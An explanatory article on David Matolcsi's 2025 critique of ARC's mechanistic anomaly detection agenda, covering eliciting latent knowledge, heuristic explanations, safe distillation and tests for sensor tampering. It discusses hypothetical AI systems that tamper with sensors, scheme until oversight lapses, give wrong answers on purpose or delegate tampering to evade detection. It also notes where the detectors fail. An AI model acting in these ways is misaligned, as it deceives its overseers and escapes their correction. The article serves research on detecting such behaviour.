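# David Matolcsi's "Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Mechanistic Anomaly Detection" (2025)

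## The post, its author and the detection method it examines

Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) is a proposed way of catching an AI system that misbehaves while its outputs still look right. The method would identify how the system usually produces a certain kind of output, and raise an alarm when the system produces it in some other way. MAD was proposed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded to do theoretical work on AI alignment. David Matolcsi left ARC in January 2025 and published a critique of MAD, "Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Mechanistic Anomaly Detection", on the forum LessWrong on 1 May 2025.

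Matolcsi joined ARC as a theoretical researcher in October 2023. By the time he wrote the post, he worked for the European AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and he opens by stating that the views are his own and not the Commission's. He also clarifies that his critique does not concern the work of ARC Evals, a better-known team at ARC that tested AI models and later became the separate organisation METR.

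The post is the second of three, which LessWrong's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* page dates to consecutive days. The first, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, came out on 30 April and examines whether ARC can find the explanations of model behaviour on which the rest of its agenda depends. The post on MAD mostly considers what ARC could do with those explanations if it had them. The third, *Low Probability Estimation*, followed on 2 May and covers the other use ARC has in mind for them. Matolcsi calls the second and third posts largely independent of each other, but both depend on the first.

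Matolcsi warns in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that his posts probably still contain serious misrepresentations of ARC's thinking. Soon after joining, he volunteered to write up the group's plans because many of its key questions weren't written down anywhere. He kept putting it off because he could never present the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, the two people who understood them most fully, and he finally wrote the posts after quitting. His reports that ARC has no answer to some problem are therefore good evidence of what an insider could learn in a little over a year of trying, but weaker evidence that no answer exists. He gives the ambitious version of the agenda roughly a 0% chance of working, whereas he says his colleagues usually gave it 10 to 20%.

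ARC supported the writing anyway and recommends the series on its blog to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. A researcher at ARC notes in a 2026 blog post that the series leaves out much of what the group now considers central. Christiano came back to ARC as executive director in August 2026, as he announced in *Returning to ARC*.

### The diamond in the vault

ARC posed the problem behind MAD before it proposed MAD itself, in its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). The report tells a story about a diamond in an automated vault. An AI model called the predictor receives footage from the vault's cameras and a sequence of actions that the vault might take, and predicts what the cameras will show afterwards. Humans judge whether the predicted footage looks good. Another model learns to imitate those judgments, and a search procedure then looks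 for action sequences whose predicted footage scores well. Many of these sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow. This is meant to be a strength, because the vault can then defend the diamond with plans that its owner could never have devised.

Because the search rewards good footage, a plan that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the cameras a false picture scores just as well as a plan that keeps the diamond in place. Making the measurements look good without making the situation good is called sensor tampering. The predictor in some sense "knows" about the tampering, since it has to take it into account to predict the footage correctly. The report's abstract describes the problem of training the model to report this knowledge of off-screen events, which ARC named eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

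Training the predictor to answer questions about the diamond may not solve the problem. Humans would have to grade the answers, and if they can see only the footage, the model may learn to report what a person watching it would believe. In *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the report, ARC described the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

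MAD is an attempt to avoid that mapping, so that nobody has to find the part of the predictor that represents "the diamond is really there". ARC would collect cases in which the diamond appears safe and is safe, and treat whatever makes it appear safe in those cases as the normal reason. For each new case, ARC would then check whether the diamond appears safe for the same reason.

### Explanations that nobody reads

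*Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (2022) sets out ARC's plan in three steps. ARC must first formalise what an explanation is, then find explanations for the behaviours that matter, and finally check whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens "because of" a particular explanation. MAD belongs to the third step.

These are heuristic explanations, which formally account for why a model's weights produce a given behaviour but fall short of proof. Mathematicians reason this way about the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. Nobody has proved it, but most mathematicians are convinced by the argument that such pairs should never run out if primes are scattered roughly at random with their known density. In the vault, the behaviour to explain is that a diamond on camera now tends to be on camera a moment later. One predictor might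 produce this pattern because it treats objects as basic things that persist. Another might simulate light bouncing off stable arrangements of atoms, so that persistence emerges from complicated physics. Proving that the second predictor's weights must yield persistent diamonds looks hopeless, but ARC hopes that a heuristic explanation is feasible.

Such an explanation could be about as large as the model, and no human needs to understand it because an algorithm will check it. The group therefore hopes to search for the explanation while the model trains. Matolcsi describes a loss function (a numerical measure of error that training pushes down) that would score the explanation's quality, and an automated process would improve the explanation as the model changes. The argument that this is feasible is roughly that if an explanation for some behaviour of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion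 parameters, takes up no more than 175 billion parameters, it should be no harder to find than the model was.

ARC concedes that explanations are not always smaller than the thing they explain. The rules of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, fit in perhaps 200 bits, yet the explanation for some regularity in it may involve a particular pattern of 250 cells. ARC's fix is to count the computation needed to run the system as well as to find it. If a pattern turns up by chance often enough to matter, a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should find it too. ARC therefore conjectures that finding an explanation takes no more computation than finding and running the model. It had neither a strong argument for this nor a clear counterexample, and it named this step as the most likely place for the plan to fail.

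Besides MAD, ARC wants to use explanations to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic when the event is too rare to show up in any practical number of test runs (low probability estimation).

### The usual reason and other reasons

Christiano gave the general statement of MAD in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), which describes joint work with Xu. It involves a function f that turns an input into a number, and a reference set D of inputs on which f varies around its average, E[f]. In practice, f is an AI model combined with some property of its output, such as whether the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. Given a new input x*, the task is to say how much of the deviation f(x*) − E[f] comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new reasons.

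MAD is meant to flag inputs that f processes in an unusual way, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. Footage of the vault in odd lighting may be unlike anything in D, even though the predictor still tracks the diamond in its usual way. An ordinary-looking input may also trigger an unusual computation. Christiano gives the example of a language model writing a story in which a character gets a factual question wrong. The model may write the wrong answer because it has not learned the right one, or because it predicts that the character would not know it. The text is the same in either case, but a working detector should be able to distinguish the two.

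Christiano applies the idea to a heist in which a robber swaps a diamond for a fake between two frames of video. Normally the picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. In the heist, the arrangement changes, and the picture stays the same because the robber studied the diamond and built something that reflects light in the same way. The explanation is different even if the replica is perfect down to the last atom. Atoms usually stay put because small disturbances are too weak to move them, whereas the heist involves an enormous disturbance engineered to leave everything looking as before. Christiano suspects that no one can steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. If someone did, he suggests, we might as well call the action "not stealing the diamond".

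ARC also hopes to catch deceptive alignment, or scheming, in which a model behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal that it will pursue later. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, uses the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A scheming model in charge of the vault might not tamper with the cameras at all. As Matolcsi describes the hope, the model may let the diamond go if it detects that no human is watching closely any more, and the detector would then have to notice that the model's internal activity no longer leads to a diamond on camera.

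### The rule for raising an alarm

The question "Does the usual explanation apply?" is too vague for a machine to check, and it could also miss tampering. Even if D contains no actual tampering, the predictor may have given tampering a small probability on D. A good explanation of its predictions would then include tampering among the reasons why diamonds appear safe, so the usual explanation would also cover a tampered input.

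In an appendix to ARC's post Christiano proposes a way round this, starting from a simplified case. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, which occur on D with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N. Some of the reasons are bad, and nobody knows which. What the people who assembled D do know, if they were careful, is that the bad ones together make up no more than a small fraction ε of the total. Call a set S of reasons "plausibly good" if it explains at least 1 − ε of the behaviour on D:

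sum of p_k over the reasons in S ≥ (1 − ε)(p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N)

The rule tests a new input against the plausibly good set that explains the least of what happened, and flags the input if that set fails to explain it. This test is deliberately pessimistic. The true set of good reasons must be one of the plausibly good sets, so if even the set that explains the least accounts for the input, the good reasons do too.

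In a constructed example, the diamond appears safe for one of four reasons: nobody came near the vault (share 0.6), a thief came and the door held (0.3), a thief got through the door and the alarm drove him off (0.0999), or somebody fed the cameras a recording (0.0001). The rule uses only the shares, not these descriptions. With ε set at 0.001, a plausibly good set must explain at least 0.999.

| Reason left out | Share that the others explain | Plausibly good? |
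|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0000 | Yes |
| First (0.6) | 0.4000 | No |
| Second (0.3) | 0.7000 | No |
| Third (0.0999) | 0.9001 | No |
| Fourth (0.0001) | 0.9999 | Yes |

Leaving out two or more reasons takes the sum below 0.999, so only two sets qualify. The rule flags an input due to the fourth reason because one of these sets omits that reason and so doesn't explain the input. It doesn't flag an input due to the third reason, because both sets include that reason. The alarm that drove off a thief is fairly rare, but not rare enough for the rule to flag it.

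Raising ε to 0.1 lets a set omit the third reason, so the rule starts flagging cases where the alarm works as intended. Lowering it to 0.00005 forces every set to include the fourth, so the rule no longer flags the recording. The constant has to be larger than the true share of bad reasons in D and smaller than the share of any good reason that the user wants to keep. Whether any value meets both conditions depends on how clean D is.

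Real explanations will not divide into separate reasons with neat probabilities, but Christiano was "quite optimistic" about extending the rule to heuristic explanations in general. There, a sub-explanation keeps some of the full explanation's mechanisms and ignores the others, and it counts as plausibly good if it still explains 1 − ε of the behaviour on D.

He adds the condition that choosing a sub-explanation must resemble picking terms out of a sum, not training a classifier that can accept or reject individual cases freely. With that much freedom, a sub-explanation could cover nearly all of D, leave out only the cases that look like x*, and still pass the 1 − ε test, so the rule would flag everything. (Christiano describes the danger the other way round, as a plausibly good reason turning up to explain any instance. On either reading, the test no longer separates good cases from bad.)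 The rule therefore needs a formal language in which one can only keep or drop a mechanism whole, and ARC was open about not yet having an adequate notion of explanation.

The rule can also fail when the behaviour has too many small causes. Suppose ε is one in a billion and diamonds appear safe for a billion equally important reasons, perhaps a billion kinds of object permanence. Each reason's share is exactly ε, so a plausibly good set can leave out any one of them. An input in which the diamond stays put because of "object permanence type 79927168" then looks the same as tampering, even though it comes from the distribution that D represents. Christiano's remedies are to make ε smaller, which requires a cleaner D, or to have the AI propose a range of plans whose reasons for success occur in about the usual proportions. He considered these false alarms mild and manageable, and worried much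 more about false alarms set off by harmless events of a new kind.

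## The simplified case: checking a fast model against a slow trusted one

Christiano's rule depends on a clean reference set and on a notion of explanation that ARC doesn't yet have. ARC therefore often worked on an easier problem called safe distillation. The trusted model, T, is slow because it writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The untrusted model, U, is smarter and has learned to solve the same problems much faster. ARC worries that U may be a schemer that matches T only until it detects that training is over. The task is to build a detector that takes about as long to run as U and flags any input x on which U(x) differs from T(x).

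Matolcsi assumes for simplicity that both models answer yes or no, so that U can plausibly learn to match T's answer almost every time. The detector, like U, may make occasional mistakes. It should rarely flag harmless cases and be very likely to flag the case where U acts against its users.

Running T on every input would be enough to check the fast model, but T is too slow for that. Training another fast model to imitate T wouldn't help, because that model could also be a schemer.

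ARC liked this case because T's answer determines whether something is an anomaly, whereas in the vault example people can disagree about whether the diamond stayed put "for the usual reason". As Matolcsi understands it, ARC considers being able to do safe distillation necessary for MAD to work at all. Failure would therefore count heavily against the method, but success would still leave the harder version unsolved.

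The detector could in principle succeed, even though it doesn't have time to run T. It only has to be as capable as U, which already solves the same problems in the time allowed. If U gives a wrong answer on purpose, it may well have worked out the right one first. A detector that looked in the right part of U could then predict T's answer.

Most of ARC's theoretical work in Matolcsi's last six months there relied on the assumption that a catastrophe detector exists, meaning a reliable check of whether an action is catastrophic, but that it is too slow to run on every action. If the detector were fast, developers could use it to filter every action, and there would be no problem left to solve. Safe distillation is a special case of this setup, because when a question has only one safe answer, the slow check can consist of running T and comparing its answer with U's.

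ARC thought developers might be able to build such a check in practice by giving a weaker, trusted model far more time per action than the stronger model gets. Matolcsi points out that nobody knows how much smarter extra time can make a model. It is also unclear whether a trustworthy model stays trustworthy when many copies of it debate each other for a very long time. ARC mostly treated the assumption as a simplification that it would later drop.

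### What to do with T

T defines the anomaly, but Matolcsi never understood how the detector was supposed to use T. His vague picture was that the detector would look for parts of U that play the same role as parts of T, and that these would indicate what T would answer. He is very pessimistic about finding such parts, and his starkest example is chess.

Let U be a strong neural network that plays chess and let T be minimax, an exhaustive search. Minimax tries every legal move, every reply to it, and so on to the end of the game, then works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best option. If every position offered thirty legal moves, looking ten moves ahead (five by each player) would mean examining about 590 trillion lines of play. A neural player can't do anything like this in the time it has. It might instead rely on learned judgments, such as that an exposed king is dangerous.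 Minimax has no corresponding step because it uses only the rules and the results of finished games. The two programs still often choose the same move. Matolcsi asks how anyone would explain this agreement, and how a detector would then notice U playing a bad move on purpose. He can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of the search.

The minimax example is fair because ARC wants methods that work in the worst case, but nobody plans to use minimax as a trusted overseer. Matolcsi isn't much more hopeful about more realistic pairs. Suppose U answers in one forward pass, a single run through the network, while T writes pages of reasoning. U might reach the answer by a different route, so an intermediate conclusion in T's reasoning may have no counterpart in U.

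If the models can also search the web, run software or consult people, their agreement is no longer a purely mathematical fact about two programs. For example, they may agree because a website is accurate, and nothing in either model's weights makes it accurate, so an explanation of the agreement would have to take some facts about the world as given.

### Brute facts and a limited budget

Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities, and they are his biggest fear about the whole agenda. For example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Barack" with "Obama". The full reason involves an election and the history behind it, none of which an explanation of GPT-2 could contain. The explanation has to stop at the fact that "Obama" usually followed "Barack" in the training data.

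Once ARC accepts some brute facts, it needs a way to exclude others. A model's good behavior whenever a prompt asks for it is also a regular pattern. If the explanation simply accepts that pattern as a fact learned from data, it will miss a scheming model.

When Matolcsi was at ARC, it planned to use a loss function to score how important each thing was to explain, rather than draw a sharp line between what needed explaining and what didn't. The search for explanations would have a compute budget, set as a percentage of the computation used to train the model. Deciding how to divide this budget is the problem of capacity allocation. The search would have to leave "Obama" as it is, but break down "the model behaves nicely in tests" into claims such as "the model wants power" and "looking nice in tests helps it get power", if those were the real reasons.

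Rewarding deeper explanations in general won't achieve this. Suppose a model knows that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation that derives both from gravity looks better than one that lists them separately. A search that rewards the connection could use up its resources rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before it reaches anything related to deception. Limiting the search to explaining the model's own thinking doesn't fix this, because that thinking may also contain many oddities whose causes the model doesn't know. Matolcsi concludes that the search should explain only what the model itself understands, though he doubts that this idea makes sense for a neural network.

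One commenter on his first post replied that ordinary training handles the same trade-off. Through gradient descent, a language model memorises "Obama" but learns a general rule about falling fruit, without anyone specifying which to do. The commenter argued that a good loss function for explanations could treat the same things as brute facts as training does, and that scheming wouldn't be among them. Matolcsi wasn't persuaded. He answered that training favours simple models that perform well, which doesn't necessarily rule out schemers. The search for explanations must also uncover scheming, even though doing so neither improves the model's performance nor simplifies the explanation. And it must do this without putting effort into explaining other phenomena that are just as irrelevant to performance.

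The catastrophe detector was supposed to help here. ARC would join U and the detector into one large model and ask why its output is so rarely "catastrophic". By tracing the signal back through the detector, ARC hoped to find the parts of U that matter for safety and use the budget on those. But if the detector works by running T and comparing answers, ARC would have to explain why U and T usually agree. That explanation will often rest on empirical regularities, so ARC would already need a way to decide which facts to accept and which to pursue. Matolcsi fears that ARC would therefore need to solve capacity allocation before it could use the detector, which was meant to solve that problem.

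### The reply of 2026

A long 2026 comment under the first post rejects the view of explanation that much of this depends on. The commenter mentions being back at ARC and distinguishes learning about data from "testing computational machinery", a phrase that also appears in *Returning to ARC*, so the comment is almost certainly Christiano's.

He agrees that the old position was worrying. In 2025 ARC expected to treat even some logical facts as brute, such as the chess player's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. It was then hard to say why "the model tells the truth" shouldn't be brute too. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system and to learn from data only what the system's inputs are like. Christiano's example is a chess-playing model that loses its queen against a particular opponent. ARC should be able to work out from the model's internals how much less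 likely it is to win (he uses 96.2% as an illustration), more accurately than it could by playing out a number of games.

In this scheme, the claim that a model always behaves nicely can't easily be accepted as a brute fact. ARC would take only facts about the inputs from data. To derive the claim from those alone, one would have to assume that the world supplies only inputs on which this particular model behaves nicely. Stating that assumption takes about as much information as describing the model itself, so a method that selects for simple facts would reject it. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes up very few parameters, so the method would accept it.

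Christiano also thinks explaining a model's computation no longer requires anything like capacity allocation. ARC used to imagine an estimator G(X|π), which estimates a quantity X with the help of an explanation π. It now imagines a family of estimators G_m(X|π), where m is the amount of computation available for the estimate. If X has no structure, π can be empty. For a trained network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single π of roughly that size that helps with typical questions about the network, though a very specific question may need a little extra advice. Nobody chooses which behaviours π should explain, because π describes whatever structure training has put into the model. It leaves out unimportant details, which the estimator handles by using more computation.

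ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of this division of labour. A circuit takes 100 bits as input, but only the first ten affect its output. By chance, it outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits. The explanation includes the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. It leaves out the 49% because there is no reason for it, and the estimator finds that figure by checking all 1,024 cases.

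### The matching sampling principle

ARC has turned this hope into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs and take the mean. ARC conjectures that for every architecture, there is an estimator that does at least as well as this sampling by reasoning from the network's structure, given a suitable explanation at most about as long as the network.

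The first version of the conjecture had a hole, since the "explanation" could simply state the average. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to give the average over x for a context chosen at random, and a short explanation can't list the answers for every context. Write A(c) for the true average and V(c) for the variance of the output in context c. For any tolerance ε (which has nothing to do with the ε in Christiano's rule), the estimator must satisfy

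average over c of (estimate − A(c))² ≤ ε² × average over c of V(c)

and it may take about as long as running the network 1/ε² times. This is the accuracy that sampling would achieve in the same time. A further version adds ARC's older conjecture that finding the explanation costs about as much as the training.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC hasn't formally defined. Roughly, this means it can't assume that cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network outputs 1 on a hundred tested inputs out of 2ⁿ, and the only available explanation implies an average of 0. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator must give 100/2ⁿ unless it has found a structural reason for a higher estimate. This restriction matters for scheming because a schemer would also behave well on the tested inputs.

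The conjecture only requires the estimator to match sampling, but ARC expects an estimator that always does so to easily outperform sampling on networks with a lot of structure. For example, if a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. An estimator that uses the three-condition structure can measure each condition separately, which takes only about three million runs in total.

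ARC has beaten sampling on one kind of neural network so far, as *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a network in which each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and applies a fixed function to the result. ARC's algorithm tracks an approximate probability distribution from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. In theory, this is faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In tests on networks with four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithm's best versions beat sampling across compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations, although they often took longer to run because ARC hadn't optimised them for the hardware.

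These networks are untrained, with random weights. The algorithm starts by assuming that activations roughly follow a bell curve, then tracks the simplest deviations from it. In a trained network, particular complicated deviations can matter much more, and the algorithm would need advice about which ones to track. ARC compares the result to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the advice after each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder. A researcher at ARC writes that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. *Competing with sampling* also mentions progress on trained two-layer MLPs, but these are much simpler than language models. In *Low Probability Estimation*, Hilton's team compared ways to estimate the probability of rare outputs from small transformers with one to four layers.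 Methods that use the model's internals beat naive sampling but lost to more sophisticated methods that don't.

ARC has also run an experiment that looks a little like safe distillation. ARC used the weights of two MLPs of different widths to estimate how far their outputs differ on average, then used the estimate to train one to imitate the other. This worked, though no better than ordinary training. But neither network reasons at length, and an average difference doesn't identify the inputs on which the two disagree.

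### Does this answer the chess objection?

Christiano's reply deals with the worry about brute facts better than with the chess example, which comes from the second post and which he doesn't discuss. His view implies that there is an explanation of why U and minimax agree, since both are programs and their agreement on a well-defined set of positions is a purely computational fact. But finding and using that explanation might take too much computation. His example of the lost queen involves a particular opponent, and anyone can play some games against that opponent to get an estimate for the explanation to beat, whereas even one comparison with minimax would take too much computation to run.

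The matching sampling principle doesn't provide a fast detector either. In ARC's statement of the principle, the network is the AI model combined with the catastrophe detector, so the time allowed for an estimate includes the time it takes to run the detector. If the detector is T, the estimator is allowed at least as much time as T takes to run. And if the question is about one particular input, there is nothing to average over, so an estimator could satisfy the principle by running both models and comparing their answers, which is what safe distillation is meant to avoid.

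ARC now has a clearer use for a slow T than it had when Matolcsi left, but it is a different use. In ARC's 2025 plan, the catastrophe detector helps define the probability that the model does something catastrophic. Developers would estimate this probability during training and adjust the model to reduce it, so nobody would have to run the detector on each action afterwards. An overseer that needs an hour per answer could be practical for this, but minimax still could not. The plan also avoids the search for matching parts, because the goal is to estimate how often the combined system reports a catastrophe, regardless of what its two halves have in common.

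A full explanation of U's structure might still help catch a deliberate blunder. If U works out the best move and then plays another one, the explanation should include the mechanisms for both steps. But someone would still need a rule for identifying the mechanism that predicts T's move, and the reply doesn't give one.

When U and T can search the web, even Christiano's version of the plan requires choosing which facts about the outside world to learn. He accepts that this is a question of capacity allocation and wants to model roughly the facts that the AI itself has learned, by learning whatever is needed to predict its training loss. ARC's researcher defends learning these facts from samples because training has optimised the model's parameters to look good to people, and perhaps to fool them, whereas nobody has optimised nature to do so (unless someone has poisoned the data). The researcher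 also says that ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real-world data. Christiano feels "pretty good" about this part and expects that if ARC fails, it will probably also fail to explain networks in purely computational settings. Matolcsi replied that he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in substance.

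## Novel but harmless events, and the test for sensor tampering

Without a trusted model to define the right answer, a detector can rely only on the reference set. Matolcsi doubts that examples alone can distinguish sensor tampering from harmless surprises.

In Matolcsi's example, a robber builds nanobots, which never appeared in the reference set, and uses them to grab the diamond. The AI guarding the vault builds its own swarm and shoots them down before the diamond leaves the vault, and the diamond falls back into place. The cameras show a diamond because there is one, and the AI has done what its owner wanted. But the diamond is still there because of physics that played no part in the reference set. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that a detector could treat this as the usual explanation for what the cameras show and still treat tampering as an unusual one.

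Matolcsi and his colleagues agreed that a detector working only from examples would sometimes raise false alarms over such events, but not on how strange an event would have to be. Matolcsi expected constant false alarms, even when a robber used a slightly different type of drill. Others thought an honest AI would set off the alarm only in much more outlandish situations. He isn't sure this was a real disagreement, because ARC had no algorithm whose behaviour anyone could predict.

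A researcher at ARC, apparently Jacob Hilton, commented under Matolcsi's first post that false positives in MAD were among the objections that concerned him most. He added that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them. ARC can't ignore the problem even if Matolcsi is wrong about drills, because it wants a method that works in the worst case.

### Three ways for a diamond to look safe

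Christiano raised this problem in 2022, in the appendix to ARC's original post on MAD. A diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defence stops a thief, or because someone tampers with the sensors. Christiano believed that his ε rule, which looks for mechanisms that the reference set can almost do without, could probably distinguish tampering from a stopped theft. But it might also distinguish a stopped theft from a day when nobody tried to steal the diamond. If the reference set contains no robberies, the absence of thieves explains every case in it, and a plausibly good set of reasons can leave out the clever defence as easily as the tampering. The detector would then flag the defence as readily as a hacked camera. Adding robberies to the reference set helps only with the kinds of robbery that somebody thought to include.

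A commenter on ARC's post argued that in important cases, we typically want an AI to do things for unusual reasons. For example, someone who asks an AI for a cancer cure has no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear on camera* for the normal reason, but can *remain healthy* for an unusual one. He was less confident in his particular strategy for separating the two than in the choice of research problem.

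He gave three reasons for pursuing MAD anyway. An AI that can't use new mechanisms may still outperform people, with plans too complicated for them to understand, as long as the diamond gets onto the camera in the usual way. For deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine. The reason he considered most important was that he saw plausible ways to solve the problem.

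In a 2023 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, Xu described a detector that flags every mechanism absent from a reference set of a million clean examples. People would inspect each flagged case and add harmless mechanisms to a whitelist. If new situations came from the same distribution as the reference set, Xu expected only about one false alarm per million cases. That figure depends on how many rare mechanisms there are. If there were a billion equally common kinds of object permanence, as in Christiano's earlier example, a million examples would cover at most 0.1% of them, and nearly every new case would raise an alarm.

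Inspecting cases also takes time, and the world may change in the meantime. Xu gave the example of a model that has only seen dates before 2024. A detector that flags any change in something that stayed constant during training would catch a scheming model waiting for a particular date, but it would also flag the harmless start of a new year. Xu hoped that general skills would count as a single mechanism, so that a model that has learned to add could add larger numbers than before without setting off an alarm. Filan asked about a case in which the devil appears and the AI can keep the diamond only by beating him at chess, a game it has never thought about. Xu conceded that this was probably a different mechanism.

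He therefore wanted to apply the test only to the diamond's appearance on camera. The diamond should appear there "for the normal reason", but it could be in the vault "for any reason", including a victory at chess.

### Two sensors and a common cause

Christiano thought this separation was impossible with a single sensor. If a camera is the only evidence that the diamond is safe, nothing marks where in the chain of causes "the diamond is safe" ends and "the camera shows a diamond" begins. He proposed adding a pressure plate under the diamond and looking for the earliest point where the causal histories of the two readings meet. Both readings are caused by the diamond being safe when nobody attempts a theft or the AI stops one, but not when a robber fakes them.

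In Xu's example, the diamond is present half the time, so each sensor reports a diamond half the time. If the readings were unrelated, both sensors would report one in 25% of cases. Instead, both do so in about 50%, because the diamond causes both readings. Any good explanation of the reference set has to include this common cause. It can leave out the possibility that both sensors fail at once, because if each fails independently once in a thousand cases, they fail together only once in a million.

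For a new input, the detector would search for a sub-explanation that meets all of these conditions:

- It still explains at least 1 − ε of the cases in the reference set where both sensors report a diamond.
- It explains why the camera reports a diamond on the new input.
- It explains why the pressure plate reports a diamond on the new input.
- It doesn't explain why both do so together.

If the search succeeds, the detector flags the input. The search should fail in the nanobot case. The sub-explanation can account for the camera reading only by including the AI's defence, which keeps the diamond safe. The reference set requires the sub-explanation to include the link from a safe diamond to the two sensors agreeing, so it explains their agreement too. If a robber has faked both readings, the sub-explanation can include "the robber altered the camera" and "the robber altered the plate" but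 leave out their joint effect, which contributed almost nothing to the reference set.

Xu acknowledged that this sounds absurd, since anyone who accepts both readings would normally accept that they occurred together. The test needs a formal language in which an explanation can contain the two facts without the conclusion that follows from them. Christiano thought this was plausible for the simple explanations ARC was using at the time, which track averages and correlations through a network. But he mostly put the remedy aside until ARC knew more about how its explanations would work.

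The test is meant to change which plans an AI chooses. In Xu's example, an AI can pull any of five levers for $1 each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber, while the fourth and fifth each make one of the two sensors report a diamond. An AI that looks for the cheapest way to make both sensors report a diamond will spend $2 on tampering. If it must also pass the test, it has to spend $3 on the wall.

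Filan pointed out that tampered readings can have a common cause too. If a competent AI is trying to make both sensors report a diamond, that goal explains both readings and why they agree. Xu answered that an explanation would have to describe how the AI altered each sensor, but he found this part of the problem confusing. Filan also worried about an AI that helps people by making their sensors more reliable, since this changes how the readings relate to one another. As a fallback, Xu suggested leaving such improvements to people, or making them gradually and collecting new clean examples after each change.

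### Half-finished tampering

Matolcsi describes a later proposal based on what he calls the fragility of sensor tampering, and he thinks Christiano's 2022 appendix was its precursor. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* explains the intuition behind both. Sensor readings normally agree because they reflect the same world, whereas tampered readings agree because someone designed them to look coherent. If that person completes only half of the tampering, the readings may disagree.

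The proposal returns to the predictor from the original vault story, except that humans now can't read the AI's planned actions. Suppose developers could find out what the predictor would forecast if the AI took only some of those actions. If the predictor forecasts contradictory footage for any subset, the full plan probably involves tampering.

Suppose a vault has two cameras, and a robber will try the door and then the window. An honest plan locks the door and bars the window. A dishonest plan lets the robber take the diamond and feeds a false picture to each camera.

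| Actions kept | Honest plan: camera 1 / camera 2 | Tampering plan: camera 1 / camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Diamond / diamond | Diamond / diamond |
| Only the first | Empty / empty | Diamond / empty |
| Only the second | Empty / empty | Empty / diamond |
| Neither | Empty / empty | Empty / empty |

The honest plan and the tampering plan produce identical footage when carried out in full. If the AI built only half of the nanobots in its honest plan, the robber might get away with the diamond, but both cameras would show the empty vault. Half of the tampering plan, however, makes the cameras contradict each other. The test doesn't depend on whether the reference set contained anything like the AI's defence, so a strange but honest defence could pass.

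### Deleting actions that nobody can read

Matolcsi calls this a clever idea that might be useful in some cases, but he doesn't see why it needs heuristic explanations. If the AI described its plan in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again. Even when the plan is unreadable, he expects researchers could make fairly crude deletions and look for contradictions. They could also add noise to the AI's internal activations, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", and see whether signs of tampering or deception appear. He considers such experiments very promising and supports people working on them, but doesn't see how they fit into the rest of ARC's agenda.

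As Matolcsi understands it, ARC hoped that explanations would offer a more principled way to delete parts of a plan, or rather parts of the reasons why it works. To his knowledge, nobody explored how to do this. ARC's work on MAD still focused on whether an AI was acting "for unusual reasons". He felt that ARC had tacked on the idea of fragility after realising that the original proposal failed on novel events, though he invites correction from anyone who knows the history better.

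The 2022 appendix suggests the connection was closer than this. Christiano's two-sensor test deletes parts of an explanation from the start, and uses the ε rule to decide which parts a sub-explanation may leave out. Matolcsi's objection holds for the version that deletes actions, which needs no theory of explanation. The 2022 version needs one, and ARC hasn't shown how to run that test on a realistic model.

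The test could also take too much computing time, since a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ subsets, or about 1.1 trillion for 40 actions. Matolcsi isn't very worried, because he expects that an efficient search could avoid checking them all. He is clearly right in the simplest case. If one of the 40 actions fakes camera 1, another fakes camera 2 and the rest don't matter, a random subset has a 50% chance of including exactly one of those two actions, which would make the cameras disagree. Ten random subsets would all miss this contradiction only about once in a thousand attempts. If the tampering also depends on a long series of preparations, random deletion will usually prevent it altogether, but removing one action at a time would still expose it and takes only 40 runs. A plan with a backup for every act of tampering would be harder to catch, since removing any single action might change nothing.

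### Hired tamperers

The test works less well when the AI delegates the tampering. Suppose its plan contains the single action "hire people to fake the cameras". Both cameras show a diamond if the AI takes this action and an empty vault if it doesn't, so no half-finished version of the plan produces a contradiction. The same is true if the AI builds another AI to do the job.

Matolcsi thinks ARC expected explanations to help here. The explanation for the good footage might include "the hired people will tamper with camera 1" and a separate statement about camera 2. Deleting one of these would restore the contradiction.

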